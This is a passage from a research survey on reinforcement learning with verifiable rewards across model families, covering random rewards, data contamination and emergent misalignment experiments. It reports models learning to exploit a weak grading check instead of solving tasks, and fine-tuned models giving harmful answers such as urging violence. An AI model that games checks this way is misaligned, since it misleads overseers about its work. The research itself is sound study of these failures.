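| Base model | Average of six benchmarks | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.3% → 18.6% | 21.2% → 75.0% | 4.2% → 15.8% |
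| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% → 22.0% | 39.7% → 79.2% | 13.6% → 23.0% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3% → 29.2% | 28.4% → 78.5% | 19.4% → 39.6% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6% → 49.6% | 78.6% → 92.0% | 43.6% → 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3% → 55.2% | 88.2% → 91.7% | 64.6% → 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9% → 61.9% | 92.9% → 95.9% | 68.6% → 82.4% |

The models differed greatly in which benchmarks raised their averages. GSM8K accounts for about 58% of Llama's average gain and two thirds of Mistral-7B's, but only 4% of Qwen2.5-7B's. On AIME 2024, Llama solved 0.2% of problems both before and after training, averaged over 32 attempts. The method worked on Llama, but the evidence that it teaches a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model to solve competition problems comes mainly from Qwen.

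Testing several families also revealed an effect of RLVR that barely appeared in Qwen. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for reasoning habits in the models' answers. Checking and working through cases became three to four times as common in Llama, DeepSeek-Math and the larger Mistral model. In that Mistral model, checking and backtracking rose from almost nothing to about half of the answers. Qwen2.5-7B and 32B had these habits from the start and barely changed. A group that trained only those two could have concluded that models don't learn to check their work through RLVR.

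The questions and prompts varied across the ten runs. Zeng and colleagues gave Llama, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-Math the easiest questions and most of the Qwen models the hardest. They also used simpler prompts for models that were poor at following instructions. Varying the questions was reasonable, because Mistral-7B got worse as the questions became harder, while Qwen2.5-7B got worse as they became easier. Any single set of questions would have put one of the two at a disadvantage.

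A gain that appears in several families can also come from the scoring program. Zeng and colleagues reported that Mistral-Small-24B's score on MMLU rose by 47.1 points after training on mathematics alone. Lyu tested the same model before and after that training, using two prompts and three answer extractors, and the gain ranged from 0 to 40.4 points. With Lyu's own extractor, the gain was 25.0 points with one prompt and 7.4 with the other.

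### Why a result can reverse when the task changes

Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math's scores on mathematics but not those of ordinary Llama models, so it is tempting to call this a Qwen effect. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, argue that the result depends on how well a model can already do the task. (They are not the Wu and colleagues who tested Qwen for memorized questions.)

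They measure this fit between model and task with pass@k. If a model writes n answers to a question and c of them are right, its estimated chance of at least one right answer in k attempts is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose two of 16 answers are right and k is 8. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight of the 16 answers, and 3,003 of them include no right answer, so pass@8 is 1 − 3,003 ÷ 12,870, or 77%. A model that is right one time in eight therefore usually gives at least one right answer in eight attempts. The model's pass@k for the benchmark is the average over all the questions.

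Wu, Wang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and logic puzzles. They trained on DeepScaleR's competition problems for the mathematics tests and on SynLogic, a collection of computer-generated puzzles, for the logic tests. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips questions on which every sampled answer earns the same reward. They also tried test-time reinforcement learning.

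The table covers three of their benchmarks. One is "Operation", a section of KOR-Bench in which the model has to apply newly defined arithmetic symbols. KOR-Bench is a set of puzzles designed to need little outside knowledge.

| Model and test | Before training | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Test-time training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 71.0% | 57.5% | 62.1% |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 38.6% | 26.8% | 41.2% |
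| Qwen, Operation | 27.2% | 82.4% | 53.6% | 55.6% |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4% | 76.0% | 69.2% | 83.6% |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5% | 42.6% | 10.2% | 1.8% |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

Correct rewards helped both models on all three tests. Random rewards made Llama worse at MATH-500 but better at Operation. Test-time training raised Qwen's score by 21 points on MATH-500 and by almost nothing on SynLogic, while it raised Llama's score by 23 points on Operation. A researcher who tested both models only on mathematics would have attributed these methods' success to Qwen, while testing only on Operation would have suggested that they work on every family.

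The likely reason is that a random reward can only strengthen or disturb what the model already does. If the model has a sound method that it uses inconsistently, strengthening it helps, but on an unfamiliar puzzle the model has little worth strengthening. Correct rewards do provide information, but only if the model sometimes finds a right answer to reward.

Many early SynLogic batches contained so few questions with mixed rewards that the researchers had to duplicate some to fill them. Random rewards are almost always mixed, so they change the model even on questions it can't solve. This may be why they cut Qwen's score on BBH, a set of multi-step reasoning tasks, from 45.2% to 32.7%.

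The same pattern appeared with two other unusual methods:

- Training on a single question brought Qwen to between 58.7% and 65.2% on MATH-500, not far below the 71.0% from the full set. On SynLogic it never exceeded 2.4%.
- Training only on wrong answers, by making them less likely, brought Qwen to 68.7% on MATH-500 but left it at 1.5% on SynLogic. Training only on right answers brought it to 24.8% on SynLogic.

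Wu, Wang and colleagues also argue that these gains don't depend on memorized questions. Given the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each Operation question, neither model completed a single question word for word, yet both improved with random rewards. This is good evidence that memorization isn't the only explanation, but it doesn't rule out that memorization contributed to Qwen's gains on MATH-500, which the same test showed to be contaminated.

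Other parts of the evidence are weaker. The study compares a Qwen base model with a Llama instruct model, so it can't separate the effects of post-training from those of model family. Qwen's starting score on MATH-500 was also low. Zeng and colleagues measured 64.6% for the same checkpoint, above the 57.5% it reached in this study after random rewards. Some of Qwen's apparent learning may therefore be recovery from a prompt poorly suited to a base model, although the 71.0% it reached with correct rewards is still above 64.6%.

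The Llama result on Operation avoids that problem because instruct models are already trained on the chat template. Random rewards raised Llama's score by only 8.8 points, though. KOR-Bench scores move in steps of 0.4 points, which implies 250 questions per section and a standard error of about 3 points for a single score. Rewarding wrong answers and rewarding formatting gave similar gains of 9.6 and 8.4 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the improvement from random rewards.

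The fit between model and task is also harder to judge in advance than the argument suggests. Wu, Wang and colleagues class Llama's fit with mathematics as weak and Qwen's fit with Operation as strong, although before training Llama scored 32.5% on MATH-500 and Qwen scored 27.2% on Operation. They base the classes on pass@k, not on single attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that a base model's pass@k generally predicts its pass@k after reinforcement learning, which gives that measure some support. But a model that starts ahead would usually finish ahead even if every model gained the same amount, so the result doesn't show that pass@k predicts the gain.

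### Differences in exploiting a flawed reward

Families can also differ in how they respond to a reward that a model can earn without doing the task. Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 review cites *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), in which Llama-3.1-8B didn't learn to exploit such a reward, while Qwen models of similar size did.

Researchers turned the number game Countdown into a small programming task with a weak automatic check, which a model could pass without solving the puzzle. A separate check, which did not affect the reward, recorded whether the model had solved it. They trained six Qwen models and two Llama models with GRPO. Only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a programming model, learned to exploit the weak check. The others got better at solving the puzzles.

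The researchers then took the six models that had behaved well and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of these solutions exploited the flawed check, and they stayed in the data because the researchers had kept every solution that passed it, as is common practice. When the six models went through reinforcement learning again, exploitation peaked at 80 to 90% of answers for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B but stayed close to zero for Llama-3.1-8B.

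These three models are similar in size and had the same fine-tuning settings, so the comparison between them is fair. Llama-3.2-3B exploited the check in fewer than 20% of its answers in this experiment, but in about 80% after the researchers trained it on a smaller set with 5 to 20% bad examples, so the comparison doesn't establish that Llama models resist flawed rewards. The researchers didn't repeat that test on Llama-3.1-8B. Not every Qwen model exploited the check often, since Qwen3-4B also stayed below 20%.

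Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in pretraining or post-training may explain Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour. The model may also have rarely tried the exploit, in which case the reward had nothing to strengthen. Gupta and Joshi point out that a model too weak to find an exploit can't learn it, so a low rate of cheating doesn't necessarily show good character.

Khalifa and colleagues also tested whether the habit carried over to HumanEval's programming problems. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of cheating among solutions that passed the visible tests rose from 3% to 38%. They ran this test on three models, all of them Qwen, so it is unknown whether the habit would spread the same way in another family.

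Llama isn't generally more robust to wrong rewards than Qwen. In the reversed-reward experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B tolerated 40% of rewards being reversed, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. Reward quality, J, is still 0.4 at 30%, so theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse. A model family that handles random errors well may handle exploitable errors badly, or the reverse.

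### When the second model is too weak

A failure on another family counts against a method only if that model could have learned the task, which is why Pang and Wang left out Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers can sometimes strengthen the weaker model first. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) worked with seven base models from four families other than Qwen, including Llama, Mistral and IBM's Granite. Reinforcement learning alone did little for most of them and left their AIME scores near zero. When the researchers added mid-training on about 27 billion tokens of mathematics, code, science and general text before the reinforcement learning, the average over six reasoning benchmarks rose from under 12 to between 29 and 42.

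RLVR can therefore work well outside the Qwen family, and a failure on a Llama or Granite model that has not been mid-trained is weak evidence against the method. But mid-training turns the control into a different model, trained on data that the researchers chose for its effect on reasoning. If the control then behaves like Qwen, the added data may be the reason.

Another solution is to choose a task on which the families have similar starting scores. Gandhi and colleagues did this with Countdown, where the families still differed in the reasoning habits they wanted to study. Researchers who want to test a method rather than explain a difference between families could use several tasks, including at least one on which the other family has the higher starting score, as Llama does on Operation.

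### Families that share data

Results from two model families are not independent evidence, because their developers train on much of the same web text. Llama-3.1-8B also completes some MATH-500 questions when given only the beginning, though far fewer than Qwen does.

Models also learn from one another's output. The mid-training data that Runwal and colleagues used includes conversations written by GPT-4 and programming solutions that the researchers kept only if Qwen's QwQ model had judged them correct. A Granite or Llama model trained on this mixture has learned partly from examples that a Qwen model selected. If it later agrees with Qwen, that is weaker evidence than agreement between models trained independently.

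The pretraining data of existing models can't be observed, so *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* pretrains a small model with Qwen2.5's architecture from scratch on generated puzzles.

A long list of models can also look more varied than it is. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) covers 18 models from seven architecture families, but nine are Qwen models, counting one base checkpoint. An average over all 18 therefore gives Qwen half the weight. The uncertainty estimates come from resampling the models, which treats four sizes of Qwen2.5 as separate evidence. Averaging within each family first would be a stricter test.

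### Cost and common practice

Each added model family increases the number of training runs. With 18 models and three random seeds, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* needs 54 runs for each method on each benchmark, or 1,404 runs per method across its 26 benchmarks.

Covering several families multiplies the compute needed for smaller studies too. Pang and Wang needed a day per run on eight H100 graphics cards. At that rate, comparing two methods on three families with three seeds would take 18 days, not counting the time needed to find settings that suit each model. Skipping this tuning saves money but favours the family on which the researchers developed the method. Cross-family work can need much less compute when the task is simple. Khalifa and colleagues trained their eight models on two A40 cards, and no experiment took longer than 60 hours.

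Nobody appears to have counted how many RLVR papers train more than one model family. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of 46 training studies used a Qwen model, but some of those studies also trained Llama or other models, and the figure doesn't show how many. Dunivin found that about five in six papers that used Qwen in early 2026 also used another family, but that count includes papers that only prompted the other models.

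A common compromise is to do most of the work on Qwen and add one check on another model family. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) runs its main experiments on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and confirms one trend on Llama-3-8B. The Llama check supports that trend but doesn't test the paper's other findings, and the paper lists its concentration on Qwen as a limitation.

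## Experiments on models whose training data are known

When a result appears on Qwen but not on Llama, researchers can usually only guess why, because neither Alibaba nor Meta publishes its training data. With open-data models, they can look for the reason in the data.

### What published data make possible

The simplest use of known training data is to search it for a test question, as Anand did with OLMo 2. A search can find the question even when the model's output gives no sign that it was in the training data.

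Researchers can also trace a model's output back to its training data. Ai2's OLMoTrace finds long runs of words in a model's answer that appear verbatim in that data and shows the documents that contain them. A match doesn't prove that the model copied the passage, and the tool misses sources that the model has reworded. Tracing an ability takes more work. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes one attempt from August 2026, in which Glenn Matlin and a co-author found that writing rich in dialogue had an outsized influence on Olmo's social reasoning.

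Developers of open-data models often publish checkpoints from throughout training. If a model's behaviour changes between two checkpoints, researchers can look up the data it was trained on in between. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) follows ten checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, taken between 1 billion and about 4 trillion tokens into training. The researchers chose this model because they knew of no better one under 10 billion parameters with enough published checkpoints.

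A third kind of experiment adds or removes training text and compares the resulting models. Adding text works with any open-weight model, but removing it requires the original data and enough computing power to train again. Ai2's smallest new model takes about a day to pretrain on one machine with eight graphics cards, while its 2.7-billion-parameter model takes about a week on 16 such machines, or roughly 900 card-days. Repeating only the stage in question, from a checkpoint saved just before it, takes much less computing power.

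### The open-data families

| Family | Parameters | Published besides the final weights |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion | Data for pretraining, mid-training and post-training; code; checkpoints |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 | 7 and 32 billion | Data, code, training logs and checkpoints |
| Olmicro | Five sizes, 275 million to 2.7 billion | Data, code, evaluation results and 1,707 checkpoints |
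| Instella-MoE | 16 billion, of which 2.8 billion are active | Data mixtures, code and checkpoints from every major stage |

The first three families come from Ai2. For OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, Ai2 also publishes a checkpoint after each step of post-training. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) uses these checkpoints to follow a model from base to instruct. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts family trained entirely on AMD's chips.

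Ai2's *Olmo 3* names Stanford's Marin and the Swiss project Apertus as other models with public data, code and weights. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds two older sources of checkpoints, LLM360 and Pythia. Pythia dates from 2023, and its largest model scores around chance on the general-knowledge test MMLU. Hugging Face has released training checkpoints for its SmolLM2 models. Nvidia publishes only the part of its Nemotron training data that it has the right to redistribute, so searching that data can show that a test question was used in training but can't show that it wasn't.

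Publishing only the post-training data isn't enough for these experiments. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) gives the example of DR Tulu, a research agent whose developers released their own data and code but built it on an open-weight model with undisclosed pretraining data.

In Ai2's tests from November 2025, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 instruct model matched or beat Qwen2.5 and came closer to Qwen3 without matching it. Ai2's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model also trailed Qwen3-32B, which had trained on about six times as many tokens. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* calls the smaller post-trained models the best "Western" ones of their size, a comparison that excludes Qwen. Alibaba has since released Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 and Qwen4, while Ai2's newest 32-billion-parameter Olmo models appear to date from December 2025, so the gap has probably widened.

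Ai2 released Olmicro on 30 November 2026 for researchers with modest hardware. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the 2.7-billion-parameter version averages 56.5 over five groups of tasks, against 56.7 for Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B, which was trained on more than twice as many tokens. Reinforcement learning raised its MATH-500 score from 37.4% to 77.3%, according to oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), a Japanese summary of the release. Olmicro falls short of some base models that emphasise mathematics and code, and Qwen3.5 does better on long documents. A similar gain from reinforcement learning in a Qwen model would raise suspicions of memorization, but anyone can search Olmicro's training data for the test questions.

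### Random rewards at 37 points in OLMo 2's training

Shao and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5-Math benefits from coin-toss rewards. Mao and colleagues used OLMo 2's checkpoints to find out when a model starts to do so. They took 25 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model from its main pretraining, which ended at 3.9 trillion tokens, and 12 from its mid-training, which added 50 billion more.

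They trained each checkpoint with GRPO for 500 steps per run, with correct rewards in four runs and random rewards in eight. The questions were arithmetic word problems that a program generated from templates, 800 for training and 200 for testing, so a memorized answer was very unlikely to help. The table gives average scores, with the best run in brackets.

| Checkpoint | Before | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
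|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | 0.9% (2.0%) | 1.0% (2.0%) |
| 462 billion | 3.5% | 5.3% (8.5%) | 3.0% (4.5%) |
| 839 billion | 3.5% | 31.1% (55.0%) | 3.0% (4.0%) |
| 3,896 billion, end of pretraining | 2.5% | 82.0% (90.5%) | 6.8% (13.0%) |
| 5 billion into mid-training | 13.5% | 99.4% (100%) | 40.3% (77.5%) |
| 50 billion into mid-training | 20.5% | 99.4% (100%) | 13.8% (23.5%) |

Mao and colleagues describe three stages. Early checkpoints are "dormant" and learn almost nothing from either correct or random rewards. Later checkpoints are "receptive" and learn only from correct rewards. In mid-training the model becomes "autodidactic", or self-taught, and can make large gains from random rewards too.

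The checkpoints at 462 and 839 billion tokens both scored 3.5% before reinforcement learning, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55%. A starting score is therefore a poor guide to how much reinforcement learning can improve a model. Wang and colleagues also found this when they varied Llama's mid-training. Matching two model families on their starting scores doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

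The third stage is much less stable than its name suggests. Of the 96 random-reward runs on mid-training checkpoints, 15 ended at 50% or higher, compared with none of the 200 on earlier checkpoints. But the average gain over all 96 was only 3.7 points, and the average score fell at four of the 12 checkpoints.

Because Ai2 published the data, Mao and colleagues could see what had changed. OLMo 2's mid-training text included GSM8K's training questions and synthetic problems in the same style. The model had therefore practised this kind of arithmetic but hadn't seen these particular questions. The rest of the text and the learning-rate schedule changed at the same time, so the comparison doesn't prove that the word problems caused the new behaviour. Repeating the stage without the word problems would test this directly.

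Results for other models and tasks were similar but not identical. Olmo 3 benefited from random rewards only later in mid-training, when four of eight runs gained more than ten points. SmolLM2's checkpoints never reached that stage. OLMo 2 learned from correct rewards far earlier on a task that required combining facts given in the prompt than it did on arithmetic. Training from the same 462-billion-token checkpoint that had barely improved at arithmetic, it reached 97.5% on this task.

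### Training two checkpoints on the same answers

Chen and colleagues had argued that random rewards help strong models because they give fewer wrong answers, so fewer wrong answers are rewarded by chance. Mao and colleagues tested whether this was the whole explanation by training two checkpoints on the same material, one from the end of pretraining and the other from 5 billion tokens into mid-training.

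Each checkpoint wrote four answers to each of 500 questions, and the researchers assigned rewards by coin toss. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets of answers, with the same rewards and the same initial LoRA adapter. They repeated the procedure 16 times.

| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Before | Average after | Best run | Runs that gained over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
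| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | 3.1% | 9.5% | 0 of 16 |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | 18.0% | 80.0% | 3 of 16 |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | 5.4% | 14.0% | 2 of 16 |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | 27.2% | 57.0% | 6 of 16 |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more on average from either set of answers. The number of wrong answers rewarded by chance can't explain this, because it was the same for both learners. Clipping can't either, because the researchers didn't use it in this experiment. What a model has already learned therefore seems to affect how it responds to the same training signal.

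The statistical support is weak. Only one of the six planned comparisons remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. It showed that the mid-training checkpoint's score changed more, up or down, when both checkpoints learned from the pretraining checkpoint's answers, but not that the score was more likely to improve.

Scoring is a bigger problem, because the pretraining checkpoint often answered a question and then invented another one, and the scoring program could grade a number from the invented part. When the researchers ignored everything from the new question onward, the pretraining checkpoint started at 41.5% instead of 2.5%, while the mid-training checkpoint started at 14.5%. Random rewards then lowered the pretraining checkpoint's score to between 21% and 29% and raised the mid-training checkpoint's to about 39%. On average, the mid-training checkpoint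 ended slightly below the pretraining checkpoint's starting score.

Some of the apparent new ability may therefore be a change in how the model presents its answers. The same scoring program produced the 3.5% starting scores of the two earlier checkpoints, so those may also hide a difference. But the 15 successful runs, which ended at 50% or higher, didn't learn the requested format. Under a stricter program that required the answer on its own marked line, all 15 scored below 50%, and 11 scored zero.

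### What this means for the memory explanation

These gains came on freshly generated problems, so leaked test questions can't be the only reason that random rewards work. Mao and colleagues found further evidence in Qwen itself. They trained the general Qwen2.5-7B on prompts that told it to solve a mathematics problem but gave random tokens in place of the problem. In four of eight runs, its score on real problems rose by more than ten points, and the best run went from about 44% to 91.5%. One run fell to zero. When the whole prompt was random, every run stayed between 43% and 51%.

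With the instruction, Llama-3.1-8B gained more than ten points in one of eight runs and fell to 3% or less in three. OLMo 2 made large gains in four of 32 runs, but its average fell from 20.5% to 17.5%. The instruction clearly made the models more changeable, but the evidence that it improved them is weaker.

Memorization may still explain part of the original result. Qwen2.5-Math can reproduce much of MATH-500 from memory, and random rewards didn't reliably help it with Wu and colleagues' new calculations. Those calculations were long chains of operations, whereas Mao and colleagues used short word problems of a kind that OLMo 2 had been trained on. Random rewards may help only when a model can already solve a problem or recall its answer, but does so inconsistently.

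### Planting test questions in the training data

Searching the training data shows whether a model saw a question, but not how much that exposure raised its score. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, measured this by deliberately contaminating models. An earlier study, *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024), covered only pretrained models and left post-training to future work.

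Kocyigit and Yildirim continued pretraining base checkpoints of Qwen2.5 (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma 3 (1 and 4 billion), each on 25 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. They made two versions of each model. For one version only, they scattered five copies of the test questions from GSM8K and MBPP, a set of Python problems, through the first 2 billion tokens. They then trained both versions with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, using only the benchmarks' training questions.

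Training on the test questions sharply raised the contaminated models' scores, especially on code. After 23 billion more tokens of clean text, the gap between the contaminated and clean versions had almost disappeared. It returned after post-training, reaching more than 2 points in nearly every case and up to 4 points for the smallest Qwen model, so further pretraining had hidden the effect of the leak without removing it.

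After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models had an advantage only on the leaked benchmarks. After GRPO, they also had a smaller advantage on GSM-Plus and HumanEval, the two comparison benchmarks, whose questions the researchers had not planted. Kocyigit and Yildirim interpret this as a more general improvement. The HumanEval result supports this better than the GSM-Plus result does, because GSM-Plus consists of altered GSM8K questions, and remembering the originals could help with those.

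The gaps are small, so they should be interpreted with caution. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so at 50% accuracy the researchers' formula gives a margin of error of about ±3.8 points for the difference between two models. That margin is probably too wide because both models answered the same questions, but it also leaves out variation between training runs. The main evidence is that the gap is in the same direction for almost every model.

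For research on Qwen, the result means a contaminated base model can inflate the gain from reinforcement learning even when its benchmark score shows no sign of contamination. In an RLVR study, the extra 2 to 4 points would be credited to the method, even if all the training questions were clean. This is much less than the 13.6 points that Zeng and colleagues measured on MATH-500, but the experiment doesn't set an upper limit. A real leak may involve many more copies, paraphrases and worked solutions, spread over the whole of pretraining.

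Kocyigit and Yildirim call their starting checkpoints clean, but nobody outside Alibaba and Google can confirm this. The comparison is still fair because both versions of each model started from the same checkpoint, but five more copies of the questions may matter less to a model that has already seen them. Repeating the experiment on OLMo would let researchers first count the copies already in the training data.

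### Limits of working with open-data models

These models are used far less than Qwen. Lambert and Brand count 14.8 million downloads for Ai2's models from August 2025 to late March 2026, and 30.7 million for Nvidia's. Qwen gained more than 600 million over roughly the same period, about 40 times as many as Ai2. A group that tests a new method on Olmo therefore has few published results to compare it with. Ai2 has tried to address this by releasing versions of its 7-billion-parameter model trained directly from the base checkpoint with reinforcement learning. In December 2025 it replaced the mathematics and code versions with ones from longer and more stable runs.

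These findings may also not carry over to stronger models. Kocyigit and Yildirim tested nothing above 4 billion parameters, and the effect of model size depended on the training method. With supervised fine-tuning, larger models gained more on the leaked GSM8K questions relative to GSM-Plus. With GRPO, that difference shrank and turned negative. It is somewhat reassuring that Mao and colleagues saw large gains from random rewards in Qwen2.5-7B as well as in OLMo. But they couldn't follow Qwen through its pretraining because Alibaba hasn't published those checkpoints.

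Public training data can also contain benchmark questions, as Anand's search of OLMo 2's training text showed. But with OLMo 2, a researcher can separately report the MATH-500 score on the 163 questions for which Anand found no match, though some of those may still appear in the data as paraphrases. With Qwen, a researcher can only sort the questions by whether the model recites them.

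## Emergent misalignment experiments on Qwen

Safety researchers also train Qwen models, usually to study how they answer ordinary questions. One often repeated experiment tests for emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples begins to behave harmfully in a broad range of situations.

### The insecure-code experiment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with a program that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Some programs let an attacker insert commands into a database query, and others set file permissions too loosely. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on secure answers to the same requests. Nature published the study in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

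The researchers then asked the models eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming. After training on the flawed code, OpenAI's GPT-4o sometimes recommended violence as a quick way to make money or called for the end of humanity. The models trained on secure code did not give such answers.

Another language model judged each answer on two scales from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes garbled answers, which a model can produce when fine-tuning damages it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the judging instructions, under which a wrong answer can still score 100 for coherence.

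The reported rate is the share of coherent answers that are misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, give the original rates as about 20% for GPT-4o, about 50% for the later GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model and the main open model in the study. When they repeated the Qwen experiment, they got 6.6%, with a 95% interval from 4.3% to 10.1%. Of all 400 answers, 4.8% were misaligned, so more than a quarter were incoherent.

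The 20% rate for GPT-4o also depends on the choice of questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On the 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein still reproduced the effect in GPT-4o on all six of their benchmarks.

### Harmful advice instead of code

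Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that models trained on insecure code often answered general questions incoherently, and that later researchers wrote new training data to avoid this. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with as few as half a billion parameters on bad medical, risky financial and dangerous sports advice. (A model organism is a model deliberately given a known flaw so that researchers can study it.) Li and colleagues note that these datasets produced more misalignment and more coherent answers than insecure code. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as consistent across model families and sizes.

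Small models and free data made the experiment affordable, and Qwen2.5 became the usual choice for it. Drake and Eberstadt, Li, Zhang and Askin all used Qwen2.5 for at least some of their work in 2026.

Turner and colleagues also got the effect from a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest correction that LoRA allows. It multiplies one column of numbers, b, by one row, a. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, that is only 8,000 numbers. If x is the input to the matrix, the adapter changes the output by:

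change in output = scale × (a · x) × b

The product a · x is a single number, so training can control how strongly each input triggers the change, but the change always points along b. If one such direction is enough to make a model broadly misaligned, the behaviour must already be easy to reach inside the model.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the rank-1 experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice, and the model again became misaligned. They had less success reproducing a sudden transition during training. Turner and colleagues had seen a clear spike in update size, but Rao and colleagues saw only a spike they considered spurious. The adapter's direction did turn sharply in the first round of bad advice, but not in later rounds.

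Rao and colleagues also alternated between bad and good advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed to realign the model, which then stayed aligned through another round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, bad advice could make the model misaligned again. Askin and colleagues report that good examples of almost any kind realigned their models, and it would be worth checking whether answer length contributed there too.

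Askin and colleagues worked mainly on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising), trained a model on misaligned answers for one combination at a time, and tested it on all twelve. Misalignment spread more easily to a new topic than to a new task. A model trained to give bad medical advice would therefore be more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a misleading medical summary. Results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct support this pattern, so it probably isn't peculiar to Qwen.

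### The training method matters

Drake and Eberstadt compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives the share of all answers that were both coherent and misaligned, averaged over the base and instruct models.

| Training data | Method | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | Full fine-tuning | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | Full fine-tuning | 13.9% |
| Extreme sports advice | Full fine-tuning | 6.4% |
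| Good medical advice (control) | Full fine-tuning | 0.9% |
| Insecure code | LoRA, rank 32 | 2.6% |
| Insecure code | Full fine-tuning | 0.1% |

In separate ratings, the sports advice scored as the most openly harmful of the four harmful datasets, but it caused less misalignment than the medical or financial advice. How harmful the examples look is therefore a poor guide to how much misalignment they will cause.

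Smaller adapters produced more misalignment when trained on insecure code. The misalignment rate fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, while the rate of insecure code tended to rise. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter can't learn the narrow skill precisely and instead strengthens a general tendency already in the model, whereas full fine-tuning has enough freedom to learn just the skill. Results from low-rank adapters may therefore overstate how much misalignment the same training data would cause under full fine-tuning.

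The explanation doesn't easily extend to other model sizes. In the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, training on insecure code produced misalignment in at most about 2% of answers at every rank. But bad medical advice produced it in about 24% of answers in the 7-billion-parameter model under full fine-tuning.

### Do misaligned models share an internal direction?

Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked inside the misaligned models in a companion paper from 2025, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. A model's activity at one layer is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers looked for the direction that separates harmful answers from harmless ones:

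misalignment direction = mean activity on misaligned answers − mean activity on aligned answers

Adding this direction to a model's activations can induce misalignment, and removing it can reduce misalignment. Li and colleagues compared the directions from models trained on different data using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. They report that most of the similarities were above 0.8, which suggested a common cause.

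Li and colleagues then tested datasets that look less alike. For example, they rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks. A dataset of unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, can also cause emergent misalignment, and they rewrote it in the same way.

| Model | Training data compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
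| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

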